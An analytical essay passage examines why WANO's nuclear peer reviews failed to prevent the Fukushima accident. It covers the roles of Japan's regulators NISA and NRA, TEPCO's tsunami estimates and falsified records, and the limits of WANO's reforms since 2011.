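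The other failure concerns what the reviews covered. WANO's station reviews looked at how people ran a plant and did not assess whether its designers had chosen the right defences. Felgate said in 2011 that the reviews had an operational focus, according to World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation*. WANO was still debating whether to add some questions about design, and he ruled out a full design review. WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, made a similar point soon after the accident. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) summarises him as saying that WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to how operators ran reactors but not yet to reactor design. The limit has largely remained. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports that WANO by then used some design information in its reviews but did not evaluate the plant's design.

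Even if WANO could have enforced every finding from its reviews, it might have missed the tsunami risk. TEPCO would have had to correct weaknesses in operations, maintenance and radiation control, which it says it did anyway. A team visiting on the morning of 11 March would have seen the plant INPO describes, in good condition with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces.

Wider reviews might also have failed if WANO had no power to compel changes. Reviewers could have pointed out that the older reactors lacked the separate housing for emergency power that TEPCO had given reactor 6. TEPCO might then have responded as it did to the Blayais reports, especially since it took no protective measures after its own staff estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. A power to compel might have made a difference with the Blayais reports, the one case in which WANO's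 advice addressed design.

Some of the weaknesses that mattered in 2011 were in training, which peer reviews ordinarily cover, so the scope of WANO's reviews does not excuse everything they left uncorrected. Reactor 1 had a backup cooling system called an isolation condenser. The reactor's operators practised on a simulator of a different reactor that had no such system, and a shift supervisor with 25 years' experience had never seen the real condenser running. During the accident, the operators were unsure whether it was working, so they set priorities based on a false picture of the plant. INPO adds that they might not have been able to restart it even if they had known it was not working. It is not public whether either of WANO's teams had noticed the gap in training.

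The peer network also failed to pass on useful emergency measures from American plants. In 2002, after the previous year's terrorist attacks, the NRC ordered those plants to prepare for losing a large part of a plant to a fire or explosion. TEPCO says the measures its crews improvised in 2011, such as pumping in water from fire engines and running instruments off spare batteries, closely resembled what the NRC had required. TEPCO had undergone WANO's reviews throughout this period but did not learn of the measures from them, and its staff had also missed what Congress and the NRC had published on the subject.

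### Hindsight

INPO warns against using its report to imply that different actions by operators and emergency staff could have completely prevented the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that the accident was preventable. In its view, TEPCO and its regulator could conceivably have foreseen a massive tsunami if they had followed international best practice, and the plant would have survived if TEPCO had upgraded its design to the state of the art. These views conflict less than they seem to, because INPO's caution is about what people did once the accident had begun, while Carnegie's argument is about the years before. TEPCO itself concedes that better preparation might have prevented the accident.

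INPO also remarks that in many respects Fukushima Daiichi and Daini were about as well prepared for a severe accident as many other stations around the world. Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked its members to check whether their plants could cope with floods, a total loss of power and other conditions beyond their design. Operators responded for every commercial reactor outside the two Fukushima stations, and the gaps they reported support INPO's remark. Among those gaps, Felgate counts 218 involving equipment that operators would need after an earthquake but that was not rated to survive one, and 203 involving procedures that operators had yet to write, revise or put into use.

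INPO's remark is about preparation for severe accidents in general and does not show that other coastal plants had underestimated the tsunamis they could face. But it does point to a limit of peer review that more leverage would not remove. Wahlström and colleagues observed that reviewers judge a plant partly by what they know from their own. A team whose home plants had the same gaps could therefore have walked through Fukushima Daiichi without noticing anything unusual.

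## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated TEPCO's reactors from 2001 to 2012, and a very different body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), has done so since. TEPCO belonged to WANO throughout. If a strong regulator gives peer reviewers more influence, WANO's findings should have had more influence at TEPCO after 2012. The comparison is rough, because the accident also changed the company's management, its finances and the public's patience with it.

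### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), whose job included expanding nuclear power. METI moved its officials between safety and energy policy posts, so a person who enforced the rules one year could be promoting reactors the next. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office checked NISA's work but mainly gave advice. Japan had nevertheless joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires members to keep nuclear regulation separate from promotion.

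After the accident, the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. It concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, NISA, which had come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. The operators knew more about their plants than the officials did, and they used this to delay or soften new rules. Both sides also wanted to keep telling the public and the courts that the existing plants were safe. Claims Journal (2016) reports that government, parliamentary and private investigations blamed collusion between regulators and industry, among other causes.

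Some of NISA's failures had little to do with capture, since no utility stood to gain from them. The Investigation Committee, a separate inquiry that the Cabinet set up in May 2011, describes one from the first day of the accident. NISA drafted a document delegating some of the prime minister's emergency powers to a headquarters near the plant. Its staff took the draft to the prime minister's office but missed the chance to have him approve it. They then left the matter unfinished, although the local headquarters repeatedly asked about it, and officials there ordered evacuations assuming they had the powers. NISA was short of competence as well as independence, and it would have struggled to judge a peer reviewer's technical findings even if it had wanted to enforce them.

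### Punishment for false records

NISA could punish an operator severely, as it did TEPCO in 2002. On 29 August that year, TEPCO disclosed that it had covered up problems at its plants. General Electric had reported two cases, and an investigation of 29 entries in TEPCO's voluntary inspection records found that staff had handled 16 of them improperly. A more serious case emerged in October, when staff at Fukushima Daiichi were found to have cheated in leak tests of reactor 1's containment vessel that were part of an official government inspection.

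NISA ordered reactor 1 to stop for a year. TEPCO then shut its other reactors in stages to check them for leaks, and by 15 April 2003 none of them was running. About 14,800 people spent some five months reviewing the company's inspection records. The president and five other executives resigned, and employees visited every household around the plants to apologise. Some reactors restarted from May, but local hostility forced TEPCO to drop its plans to use plutonium fuel at two reactors.

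These penalties resemble what happened at Peach Bottom, where the two top executives left after a long shutdown. Japan therefore had an outside power that could hurt an operator, and the penalty S in the inequality C < R + pS was very large. But TEPCO faced that penalty for dishonesty in an inspection. An operator that honestly told WANO it saw no need for flood protection ran little risk of being penalized in the same way.

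The government's own rules had also encouraged the dishonesty. Since the 1970s Japanese operators had been finding stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in a corrosive environment such as reactor water. Whenever an operator found a crack, the regulators required it to restore the part to its original design performance, which meant a long shutdown. In the 1975 financial year TEPCO's reactors ran at about 19% of their capacity. TEPCO names these shutdowns as an underlying reason for the cover-ups, because they gave staff who thought a crack was harmless a strong motive to leave it out of the records.

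In 2003 the authorities approved new maintenance guidelines that allowed for ageing and drew on fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow. An operator could now report a small crack and argue that the reactor could safely keep running. This change may well have encouraged honest reporting more than the resignations did.

It did not end falsification at TEPCO. In November 2006 the company announced that staff had falsified seawater temperature data for two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The extensive search of 2002 and 2003 had missed this. A company-wide investigation followed, and in April 2007 TEPCO published its findings and added a way for employees to report misconduct.

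TEPCO's task force later judged that the reforms after both scandals had taught people to put manuals above everything else. One of those reforms, a reorganisation of TEPCO's stations after 2002, also split an engineering group's work between two other groups, which left no group at a station responsible for reactor safety as a whole. The punishment made TEPCO more careful about its records but left fewer people to ask whether a plant could survive a disaster.

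### Severe accidents left to the companies

NISA pressed much less hard on severe accidents, which damage a reactor's core beyond anything the plant's design allows for. In July 1992 its predecessor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, asked the utilities to prepare for such accidents but did not legally require them to. From 1994 to 2002, TEPCO added vents to relieve pressure in the containment vessels and connections that let neighbouring reactors share emergency generators. It then largely stopped, and took no notable measures against natural disasters, although its specialists expected these to pose a greater danger than failures inside the plant.

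When the government considered making severe accident measures compulsory, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, a lobby group that included TEPCO, strongly opposed the idea. According to TEPCO, the federation's reasons included cost and a lawsuit by opponents of Shikoku Electric's Ikata plant, who sought to cancel its permit. The utilities feared that a new safety requirement would help such cases by suggesting that plants without the measures were not safe enough.

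The government had reason to share this fear because it was the defendant in suits over the permits it had granted. A utility that added protection on its own would have seemed to admit that its plant was dangerous. Only a regulator could have solved this problem, by ordering every utility to add protection at once, so that none would have had to make that admission. NISA did not issue such an order, and WANO had no power to.

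NISA also failed to pass on useful information. TEPCO's dealings with WANO showed that it had missed the emergency measures American plants adopted after the attacks of 2001. In 2009 the NRC asked TEPCO to assess the effects of an aircraft crash, and TEPCO's manager responsible for reactor safety asked NISA about this. TEPCO says he learned nothing. The Diet commission found that NISA had known of the American measures but had not shared them, and thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them.

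A regulator that asks for little can weaken peer reviewers. TEPCO's nuclear staff received so many official instructions that they tended to think following them was enough. Peer reviewers ask for more than the law does, and an operator that thinks compliance is enough can answer that the government is satisfied. The staff who set aside WANO's reports on the flood at Blayais gave roughly that answer when they pointed to existing regulations.

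### TEPCO's tsunami estimates

The tsunami hazard at Fukushima Daiichi was a matter on which NISA could have overruled TEPCO. The company revised its figure several times:

| Year | Basis | Height, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest tsunami on record, from the 1960 Chile earthquake | 3.1 |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 |
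| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The tsunami itself | 14–15 |

TEPCO acted on the 2002 figure by raising pumps and making buildings more watertight. But the engineers' method assumed no source of tsunamis in the deep trench off Fukushima, because there was no record of a big one there. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research office said a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along that trench. NISA could have required operators to design for such an earthquake, but it left the plant's licence unchanged.

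In 2006 NISA organised a study group on flooding, which TEPCO attended as an observer. A trainee at TEPCO's head office used the discussions to work out how increasingly high tsunamis would affect reactor 5 at Fukushima Daiichi and what might protect it. The task force later found some of the trainee's proposals useful even in hindsight, but TEPCO did not seriously consider them at the time.

New earthquake guidelines that September gave NISA another chance to address tsunami risk, because they required operators to recheck their existing plants and cover tsunamis in their final reports. TEPCO did the 2008 calculation as part of this work. In June and July of that year, its managers considered a flood embankment that would cost tens of billions of yen and affect the surrounding area. They also debated whether the calculation was reliable, and decided they could not confirm that it was technically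 valid. In June 2009 the company asked the engineers' society to study the question. The employee coordinating the work worried about the delay, and in August 2010 TEPCO formed a group to examine countermeasures without waiting for the society's answer.

Asking for a second opinion was defensible, since nobody had recorded a large tsunami from that part of the trench. But TEPCO could have waterproofed its battery rooms or bought backup power supplies without an agreed tsunami height, and it now says such steps might have prevented the worst of the accident. Its managers thought only a complete defence would satisfy the regulator and local people, and that admitting the need for one would lead both to demand excessive measures.

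TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami and too late for NISA to act on it. NISA's greater failure was to let the recheck take so long while the reactors ran. TEPCO had still not delivered its final report and had faced no penalty for the delay. If NISA had required a reactor to shut down when its report was late, TEPCO would have had a reason to settle the tsunami question by a fixed date.

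Whether an order from NISA would have saved the plant is disputed. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe compensation to people who had fled the accident. The majority reasoned that a seawall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the actual tsunami was larger and struck from a different direction. One judge dissented and argued that the government should have required watertight equipment as well as a wall. The dissent is more convincing on this point if, as TEPCO concedes, modest waterproofing could have helped. WANO had no power to order either measure.

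### Independence and powers after 2012

The NRA opened in September 2012 as a five-member commission appointed by the prime minister with the Diet's consent. It reports administratively through the environment ministry, so METI no longer controls nuclear safety. In its guiding principles, the NRA promises to make decisions free from outside pressure and to move away from the "previous ineffective approach" to regulation.

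Japan also changed the law so that the NRA could apply new safety standards to old plants. In 2013 the NRA issued standards that made severe accident measures compulsory and required operators to reassess their tsunami and earthquake hazards. By then nearly all the country's reactors had stopped. NISA had let reactors run while operators studied possible dangers, but the NRA kept each reactor idle until its operator showed that it met the new standards, so the company now bore the cost of delay.

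The NRA has shown that it will refuse to let a reactor restart. In November 2024 it rejected Japan Atomic Power Company's application to restart reactor 2 at Tsuruga because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was the NRA's first formal refusal under the new standards.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had more difficulty becoming competent than becoming independent. In January 2016, an IAEA team led by Philippe Jamet, a French regulator, reviewed the NRA. This was a peer review of a regulator, not an operator, by other regulators. The IAEA (2016) credited the NRA with independence and transparency but said it needed more technical competence before further restarts. The NRA's inspectors reacted to events, followed an inflexible routine and did not have free access to plants. Fox News' *japan to raise nuke safety check competency per iaea review*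 reported that Japan's 150 inspectors took a two-week course, while the 1,000 in the United States had two years' training.

According to Claims Journal, the IAEA had raised the same problem with inspections in 2007, when NISA was the regulator, and Japan had not acted. This time the NRA said it would seek a change in the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some of them to the United States for training. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an IAEA team returned in January 2020 and found that Japan had strengthened inspections. Inspectors could now enter a plant unannounced at any time. The IAEA still wanted the NRA to put its new management system fully into practice and to oversee workers' radiation protection more closely.

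The IAEA had no more power to compel Japan in 2016 than in 2007. The difference was that its advice now went to a new regulator, which had its own reasons to follow it because it needed to win back public trust. This is fairly good evidence that peer review can succeed without a penalty if the recipient wants to improve. It is weaker evidence that peer review would work on an operator that would rather save the money.

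A further IAEA mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the agency sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). In March, Japan's ambassador said the mission had confirmed that Japan had further strengthened its regulatory framework (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). He represents the government under review, so his summary deserves some caution.

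The day after the mission began, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, questioned the NRA's independence. CNIC (2026) judged the regulator against the Diet commission's recommendation that it be independent of both the operators and the government bodies that promote nuclear power. Pressure from those government bodies is growing. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants more reactors running, and in July 2026 the government announced a policy to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

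### The order against Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The new regulator's clearest use of its power over TEPCO concerned security. In September 2020 an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. The NRA also learned that equipment for detecting intruders had broken down and that TEPCO had not put adequate substitutes in place. In April 2021 it ordered the company not to move nuclear fuel at the plant. This kept TEPCO from loading fuel into the reactors and so blocked any restart, even though reactors 6 and 7 had passed the NRA's safety review in 2017.

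The order stayed in force for 32 months, until 27 December 2023, when the NRA accepted that TEPCO had improved. Because the reactors were already idle and the company also lacked local consent to start them, nobody can say how much electricity generation the order itself prevented. But TEPCO had to satisfy inspectors that it had changed the way it managed security, and paperwork alone was not enough.

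Local consent took almost two more years. The governor of Niigata, where the plant stands, approved a restart in November 2025. TEPCO restarted reactor 6 in January 2026, its first reactor restart since the accident, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. By custom, Japanese utilities seek a governor's agreement before restarting a reactor. This gives governors leverage that an American peer reviewer's allies don't usually have, though governors use it for their own reasons and cannot see confidential peer reviews.

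*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reported in June that the spent fuel pool at reactor 6 was 88% full and that the plant's pools would fill within five years. TEPCO had planned to restart reactor 7 in August 2029. *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world's largest nuclear plant* (UA.News, relaying a report from OilPrice) says that in September 2026 TEPCO found a problem with the strength of a concrete structure there, and that the contractor thinks the restart could slip by more than a year. The NRA requires the structure to withstand a deliberate aircraft crash, and TEPCO cannot start the reactor until it does. Before 2011, TEPCO had overlooked American measures against the same threat.

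Fifteen Japanese reactors have restarted since the accident. News reports give different proportions because some use the 54 reactors that existed in 2011 as the total, while others use the 33 that remain candidates for operation.

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

A stronger regulator did not end falsification in the industry. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake-resistance data for its Hamaoka plant. The company had been seeking permission to restart reactors 3 and 4, and it said it might have underestimated the shaking the plant could face. In July the NRA announced that Chubu had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*, the company announced on 14 September that its president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, would resign, and it withdrew its application.

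Keeping plants shut until they pass a review gives operators a reason to make repairs quickly, but also to hide any problem that would lengthen the review. Using the earlier invented figures, if honest data would require a $30 million repair and keep a plant shut for another 180 days at $1 million a day, reporting it would cost the operator $210 million.

If the regulator punishes a lie by keeping the plant shut for an extra year, at a cost of 365, an operator gains on average by lying unless the chance of discovery is above 210/365, or about 58%. If discovery sets the plant back ten years, at a cost of 3,650, the threshold drops to about 6%. Because Chubu withdrew, it would have to begin again, so its case should deter other operators more than a short suspension would.

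The Hamaoka case also follows the pattern of 2002. In both cases, the state exposed or punished a lie in a formal submission, and senior executives left. It is less clear whether an operator would now face similar consequences for ignoring honest criticism from its peers.

### JANSI and the test of peer pressure

Japan's operators had already tried twice to create a body for reviewing one another. In 1999 workers at a fuel factory in Tokaimura used an illegal shortcut to process uranium and set off a nuclear chain reaction, which killed two of them. Thirty-six companies responded by founding the Nuclear Safety Network, which carried out peer reviews. In 2005, after TEPCO's cover-ups had damaged the industry's reputation, the newly founded JANTI absorbed the network. JANTI's reviews of Fukushima Daiichi apparently had no more effect on the plant's flood defences than WANO's.

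The Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) replaced JANTI in November 2012, two months after the NRA opened. The industry modelled it on INPO. JANSI reviews stations and grades them. It does not publish the grades, but it gives the results to the operators' chief executives and also brings the executives together. In principle, this raises R, the harm done by peers' disapproval, in the same way as INPO's ratings do.

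Unlike American utilities, which have a mutual insurer, Japanese operators buy nuclear insurance from a pool of commercial insurers. It is unclear whether a poor JANSI grade has ever raised a company's premium. If grades don't affect premiums, JANSI lacks a means of pressure that INPO may have.

Japanese operators have a financial stake in one another's conduct. Since 2011 a state-backed fund has paid for TEPCO's compensation to victims, and every nuclear operator in the country contributes to it. The other operators are therefore already paying for TEPCO's accident, whereas an American utility would owe its retrospective premium only after an accident. This gives JANSI's members good reason to want it to be strict. But a company's contribution doesn't depend on its JANSI grade, so the fund does not reward a well-run plant or penalise a bad one.

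TEPCO's own 2013 reform plan created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office that reports directly to the board and monitors the executives who run the nuclear business. This could help reviewers. INPO reached Philadelphia Electric's directors only after the NRC had shut the plant, whereas an internal office could in principle tell TEPCO's directors much sooner that managers were ignoring a review. But the office was already in place when the security failures of 2020 happened.

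There is little evidence that peer review gained force in Japan after 2012. No public case shows a Japanese operator resisting criticism from JANSI or WANO and then giving way because of the NRA's presence. No one has published a count of the findings that operators corrected before and after the change, and such a count would not settle the matter, since TEPCO says it acted on every finding even before the accident.

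The two best-known failures since 2012 are not a fair test of whether operators listen to peer reviewers more carefully. The breaches at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa concerned site security, which INPO does not list among the areas for a peer review. The Hamaoka case concerned the earthquakes that the plant should withstand, and WANO has not reviewed such design decisions in depth. Operators could have listened more carefully to reviewers on training and maintenance in the same years without anyone outside the industry knowing.

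The timing makes it even harder to isolate the regulator's effect. The NRA and JANSI began within weeks of each other, after an accident that had frightened every operator in the country. Most reactors then stood idle for years, so review teams had less operating work to observe, and companies concentrated on the changes they needed for a licence. Better behaviour during this period could have come from the new regulator, the new peer body, fear of another accident or the wish to restart reactors.

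The NRA may still help peer reviewers. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced and may find a weakness that a peer team recorded the month before, which raises p, the chance that ignoring the weakness will bring a penalty. This applies only to weaknesses that the NRA's rules cover or that look dangerous enough for it to intervene. For other weaknesses, a Japanese chief executive still answers mainly to colleagues who have promised to keep his results secret.

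## What WANO changed after 2011 and what it still cannot do

In August 2011, less than five months after the Fukushima accident, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, asked in a talk in Oxford whether WANO had failed. That October, WANO's members approved a large package of reforms. Most of the reforms help WANO find weaknesses sooner or describe them more clearly to the executives responsible. They do much less to penalize executives who don't act on those findings.

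### A duty that members could miss

By 2011 WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once, and its performance figures had improved over twenty years. These figures cover how much of its full output a reactor can supply, how much it loses unexpectedly, and how often it shuts down automatically. But Felgate said the figures had levelled off over the previous five years. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the world's plants had not closed.

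Members were also missing WANO's targets. WANO wanted one event report per reactor per year, but about 30 reactors, roughly 7% of those outside Fukushima Daiichi, had none. Twenty-one stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and the same areas for improvement kept recurring.

WANO made reviews an obligation of membership in 2006, when it set the six-year interval. Its managing director, Felgate, still described them as voluntary four years later. In NucNet's *WANO peer review milestone a significant accomplishment* (2010), he praised the fact that every reactor in the world had "voluntarily signed up to a peer review".

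The longest gaps between reviews, of up to 13 years, look worse than they were, partly because a 13-year gap that ended in 2011 began in 1998, well before the rule. Some of the delay may also have been WANO's fault, if its regional centres had too few reviewers, and fining the late stations would not have fixed that. When WANO later shortened the interval, it said that the Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres would have to hire and train more staff, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

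WANO began to reorganise before the 2011 accident. Its original rules allowed one ordinary voting member per country, but in February 2010 the members opened membership to any owner or operator of a nuclear power or reprocessing plant. They also put more chief executives on the Governing Board. In World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety*, Felgate argued that any chief executive who did not care about the safety of other companies' plants would "risk the investment of every other". Rees used the same idea of mutual dependence to explain INPO. It gives chief executives a reason to want a strict WANO, but the 2010 changes gave them no new way to be strict with one another.

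### The Shenzhen vote

The Governing Board set up a commission on 30 March 2011 to work out what WANO should change. It had 14 members from 12 countries, by WANO's count, and Tom Mitchell, chief executive of Canada's Ontario Power Generation, chaired it. Nearly all of the 14 ran or had run nuclear operators. Two came from Japan, one from Kansai Electric and one from the industry body JANTI. The commission had no members from TEPCO or from any regulator.

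The commission made five recommendations:

- widen the scope of WANO's work, especially to emergencies and severe accidents;
- plan a worldwide industry response to a nuclear emergency;
- make WANO more credible, mainly by changing its peer reviews;
- make WANO more visible;
- improve the quality of everything it provides to members.

WANO's members unanimously approved the package on 25 October at a general meeting in Shenzhen, China, attended by about 600 people. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed gaps in its work, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Its chairman, Laurent Stricker, had been blunter in April, saying that the industry had been overconfident, Physics Today reported.

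WANO turned the recommendations into twelve projects. Six concern accidents and hazards: emergency preparedness, an emergency support plan, severe accident management, early notification of events, spent fuel storage, and design. These respond directly to Fukushima, and some filled large gaps. Emergency preparedness, for example, was not a core part of a peer review before 2011. But these projects mostly add to what a reviewer can criticise. Whether an operator acts on the criticism depends more on the other six, which changed how often WANO visits, whom it reviews, and what it does with the results.

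### More visits, and visits to head office

WANO now reviews each station every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit two years after each review. If a plant starts to decline at a random moment and only a visiting team can notice, the decline goes unnoticed for an average of three years when visits are six years apart, and one year when they are two years apart. The actual gain was smaller, because most of WANO's regions already made follow-up visits before 2011. Reviewers who return after two years are also more likely to find the managers who promised to fix a fault still in their posts.

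Moving from a six-year to a four-year cycle meant 50% more full reviews each year, a heavy burden for WANO, which borrows many of its reviewers. WANO did not include Atlanta among the centres that had to grow, presumably because INPO runs that centre and already had the staff.

In a corporate peer review, the team visits the operator's head office and examines governance, how executives oversee and monitor the plants, staffing and communications. WANO had already reviewed TEPCO's head office this way in 2008. At Shenzhen, the members agreed that every operator would have such a review within six years, and WANO has since made the reviews compulsory every six years.

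This reform addresses the problem Pate described at Peach Bottom, where the causes lay with executives whom a plant inspection did not reach. It also gives the findings to people who can release money and staff, but these are often the people the review criticises. WANO presents its peer review reports to a member's senior management, and its public descriptions do not promise the directors a copy. INPO made its breakthrough at Philadelphia Electric only when it could bypass the two top executives and address the directors.

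### A grade for every plant

Each power plant now also receives the WANO assessment at its peer review, a single number from 1 (best) to 5, similar in form to INPO's ratings. The number summarises how the plant's safety compares with the rest of the industry worldwide. Every member with a power reactor has had to accept an assessment since 1 September 2014 (WANO, 2015).

The grade goes to the operator's chief executive and is confidential, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). WANO presents it as a guide to where extra resources would help most, and has not publicly attached a penalty to a 4 or a 5. INPO discloses its ratings when chief executives meet. WANO's head in 2017 still only hoped that chief executives would discuss their grades, so an executive with a 5 may feel ashamed of it but does not have to tell his peers.

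Sharing the grades would help, though perhaps not enough. In the earlier invented example, a repair costs 30, and the remote outside penalty adds only 3.65 to the cost of ignoring the fault. If shared grades tripled the cost of disapproval from 5 to 15, ignoring the fault would still cost only 18.65. Without a stronger outside power, disapproval would have to cost more than 26.35, over five times the original figure, to make the repair cheaper than ignoring the fault.

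The case for the grade is stronger when a chief executive does not know how bad his plant is. His own managers may have told him for years that it is about average. A 4 from people who have seen dozens of plants could change his mind without any threat.

### Design, other reviewers and WANO's own offices

WANO's reviewers still don't judge whether a plant's design is good enough. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, explained in Nuclear Engineering International in 2018 that they look instead at how the operator manages the design: who has authority over it, who is responsible for it, and how the company maintains the assumptions behind it.

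Such a review could have raised useful questions for TEPCO. No group at its stations was responsible for reactor safety as a whole, and its staff screened out the Blayais reports without any senior manager taking part. A reviewer could have criticised both without calculating a tsunami's height. But TEPCO had a habit of closing each finding neatly, and it could have closed these by assigning someone the responsibility and writing a procedure, without changing its tsunami estimate.

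WANO can also accept another body's review in place of its own, if that body meets WANO's criteria. It recognised INPO's corporate reviews in this way in February 2016. In 2012, Stricker told a ministerial conference in Fukushima Prefecture that WANO also planned to recognise the IAEA's safety missions (*A stronger need for safety, a stronger need for WANO*). Recognition saves an operator from preparing for two similar inspections and frees reviewers for plants that need them more. The risk is that WANO might accept a less rigorous review. With INPO, the risk is more that recognition would look biased, because INPO's chief executive sat on WANO's board in 2015.

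In the last of these projects, WANO reviews itself. Teams assessed the four regional centres and the London office between March and November 2012, starting with Atlanta, and returned in 2014. WANO planned to repeat the cycle every four years. Consistency between regions matters for leverage, because a plant that fairly receives a 3 from a strict centre would feel unfairly treated if a lenient centre gave similar plants a 2.

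WANO's London office has limited means of correcting a regional centre that is too lenient. WANO slides describe the regional centres as responsible to London for carrying out policies and programmes, but to their own regional boards for the quality of their work. Those boards represent the operators that the centres review. WANO's 2015 long-term plan acknowledged the difficulty and said staff must "behave and think independently of member influences". The Governing Board that approved the plan consisted mostly of executives from member companies.

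### What outsiders can check

By 2018 WANO described all twelve projects as complete. Prozesky wrote that every member had received at least one corporate review, which would mean WANO met the six-year deadline set at Shenzhen. He also said members had made around 6,000 safety improvements and nuclear safety had improved overall.

The claims about procedures are credible because WANO published the rules, the trade press reported them, and a few visits fit the new timetable. For example, WANO reviewed Russia's floating plant at Pevek in 2022 and again in 2026, four years apart. But one plant can't show that all 21 late stations have caught up, and WANO never named those stations.

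It is much harder to check whether the reforms made plants safer. Prozesky gave no breakdown of the 6,000 improvements, so the count could include both new dikes and revised forms. Regulators also ordered many changes after Fukushima, so operators may have had to make some of the 6,000 anyway. An update of Felgate's 2011 comparison would be more useful, because it would show whether the worst quarter of plants had moved closer to the best. The share of findings that recur at the next review would be better still, because it would show directly whether operators act on them.

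WANO is unlikely to publish such evidence plant by plant. One of the twelve projects was called "visibility and transparency", but WANO used "transparency" to mean sharing information among its members. Mitchell, who headed the 2011 commission, chaired WANO from 2019 to 2025. When he stepped down, he told World Nuclear News that WANO works best when operators can talk openly and directly with each other (*WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*). His successor, José Gago, did not foresee a higher public profile for WANO, though he expected the debate to return.

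### Quarterly monitoring

Since then WANO has moved from occasional inspection towards continuous monitoring. By the end of 2025 it was using a system called enhanced performance monitoring at more than 400 reactors, most of the world's fleet (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). WANO collects data on about 60 indicators every quarter. Some, such as a growing maintenance backlog, can give warning before anything breaks. AI tools that WANO helped build use records from 35 years of peer reviews to predict how a plant's performance will change.

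WANO staff discuss each plant's results at what WANO's *Overview of services* calls a collegial review meeting. They check that they have identified the plant's weaknesses correctly and place the plant in an "engagement category" based only on its performance. The category determines how much support the plant receives. WANO's experts then take the results to their counterparts at the plant in a second meeting.

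A quarterly check would catch a decline after about six weeks on average if the decline showed up in the data at once, while a visiting team could take a year or more. But some problems would never show up. A crew that sleeps on night shift, as at Peach Bottom, might leave little trace in the data for months. Operators also supply the data, and TEPCO and Chubu both falsified records. WANO has not published how often its predictions are right.

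Early warning can still get repairs done without extra pressure, because problems are often cheaper to fix when they are small. Suppose the fault in the example, which costs 30 to repair after years of neglect, would have cost only 8 in its first few months. The same operator, facing a combined 8.65 from disapproval and the remote outside penalty, would now make the repair. Monitoring may therefore be WANO's most effective reform since 2011.

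It works less well where the repair is expensive from the start, like a flood wall. It also depends on the operator wanting help. WANO's current chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, told Dalton that a member who recognises a declining trend asks WANO for further support, but he did not say what happens when a member sees the trend and does not ask.

One advantage of offering support instead of punishment is that operators have much less to fear from reporting bad figures honestly, because the only result is a visit from experienced colleagues. TEPCO's managers, by contrast, feared that admitting a danger could lead to a long shutdown, which gave them a reason not to look for it. If WANO punished operators in its lowest category, it might receive better figures but learn less about the actual condition of their plants.

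### Looking for a penalty

The main reforms compare as follows:

| Reform | What it adds to WANO's information | What pressure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Station reviews every four years, follow-up at two | Weaknesses come to light sooner | Reviewers return sooner to check on promises |
| Corporate reviews | Causes at head office | Executives hear criticism of their own work |
| WANO assessment | One comparable number per plant | Embarrassment, if other chief executives know the number |
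| Design-informed reviews | How the operator manages its design | Little |
| Recognition of other reviews | Little, though it frees reviewers | Depends on the other body |
| Reviews of WANO's offices | Differences between regions | Falls on WANO's staff, not on operators |
| Quarterly monitoring | Early signs of decline | More frequent meetings about weak results |

In the inequality C < R + pS, these reforms can raise R somewhat and sometimes lower C, but none clearly raises p, the chance of an outside penalty, or S, its size.

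The 2011 package may have included sanctions at first. That August, Felgate listed likely changes, the last of which was making members more accountable for their obligations. After the vote, a nuclear news blog said the package included "sanctions to apply for non-compliance" (Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*). This evidence is thin: World Nuclear News did not mention sanctions when it covered the same vote, and none of WANO's twelve projects was about them.

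The members may have approved sanctions that WANO never put into practice, or the blog may have overstated a vaguer promise. The blog also did not define non-compliance. It could have meant refusing to host a review, which is easy to prove. Punishing an operator for failing to correct a finding would be much harder, because WANO would first have to decide whether an incomplete repair was good enough.

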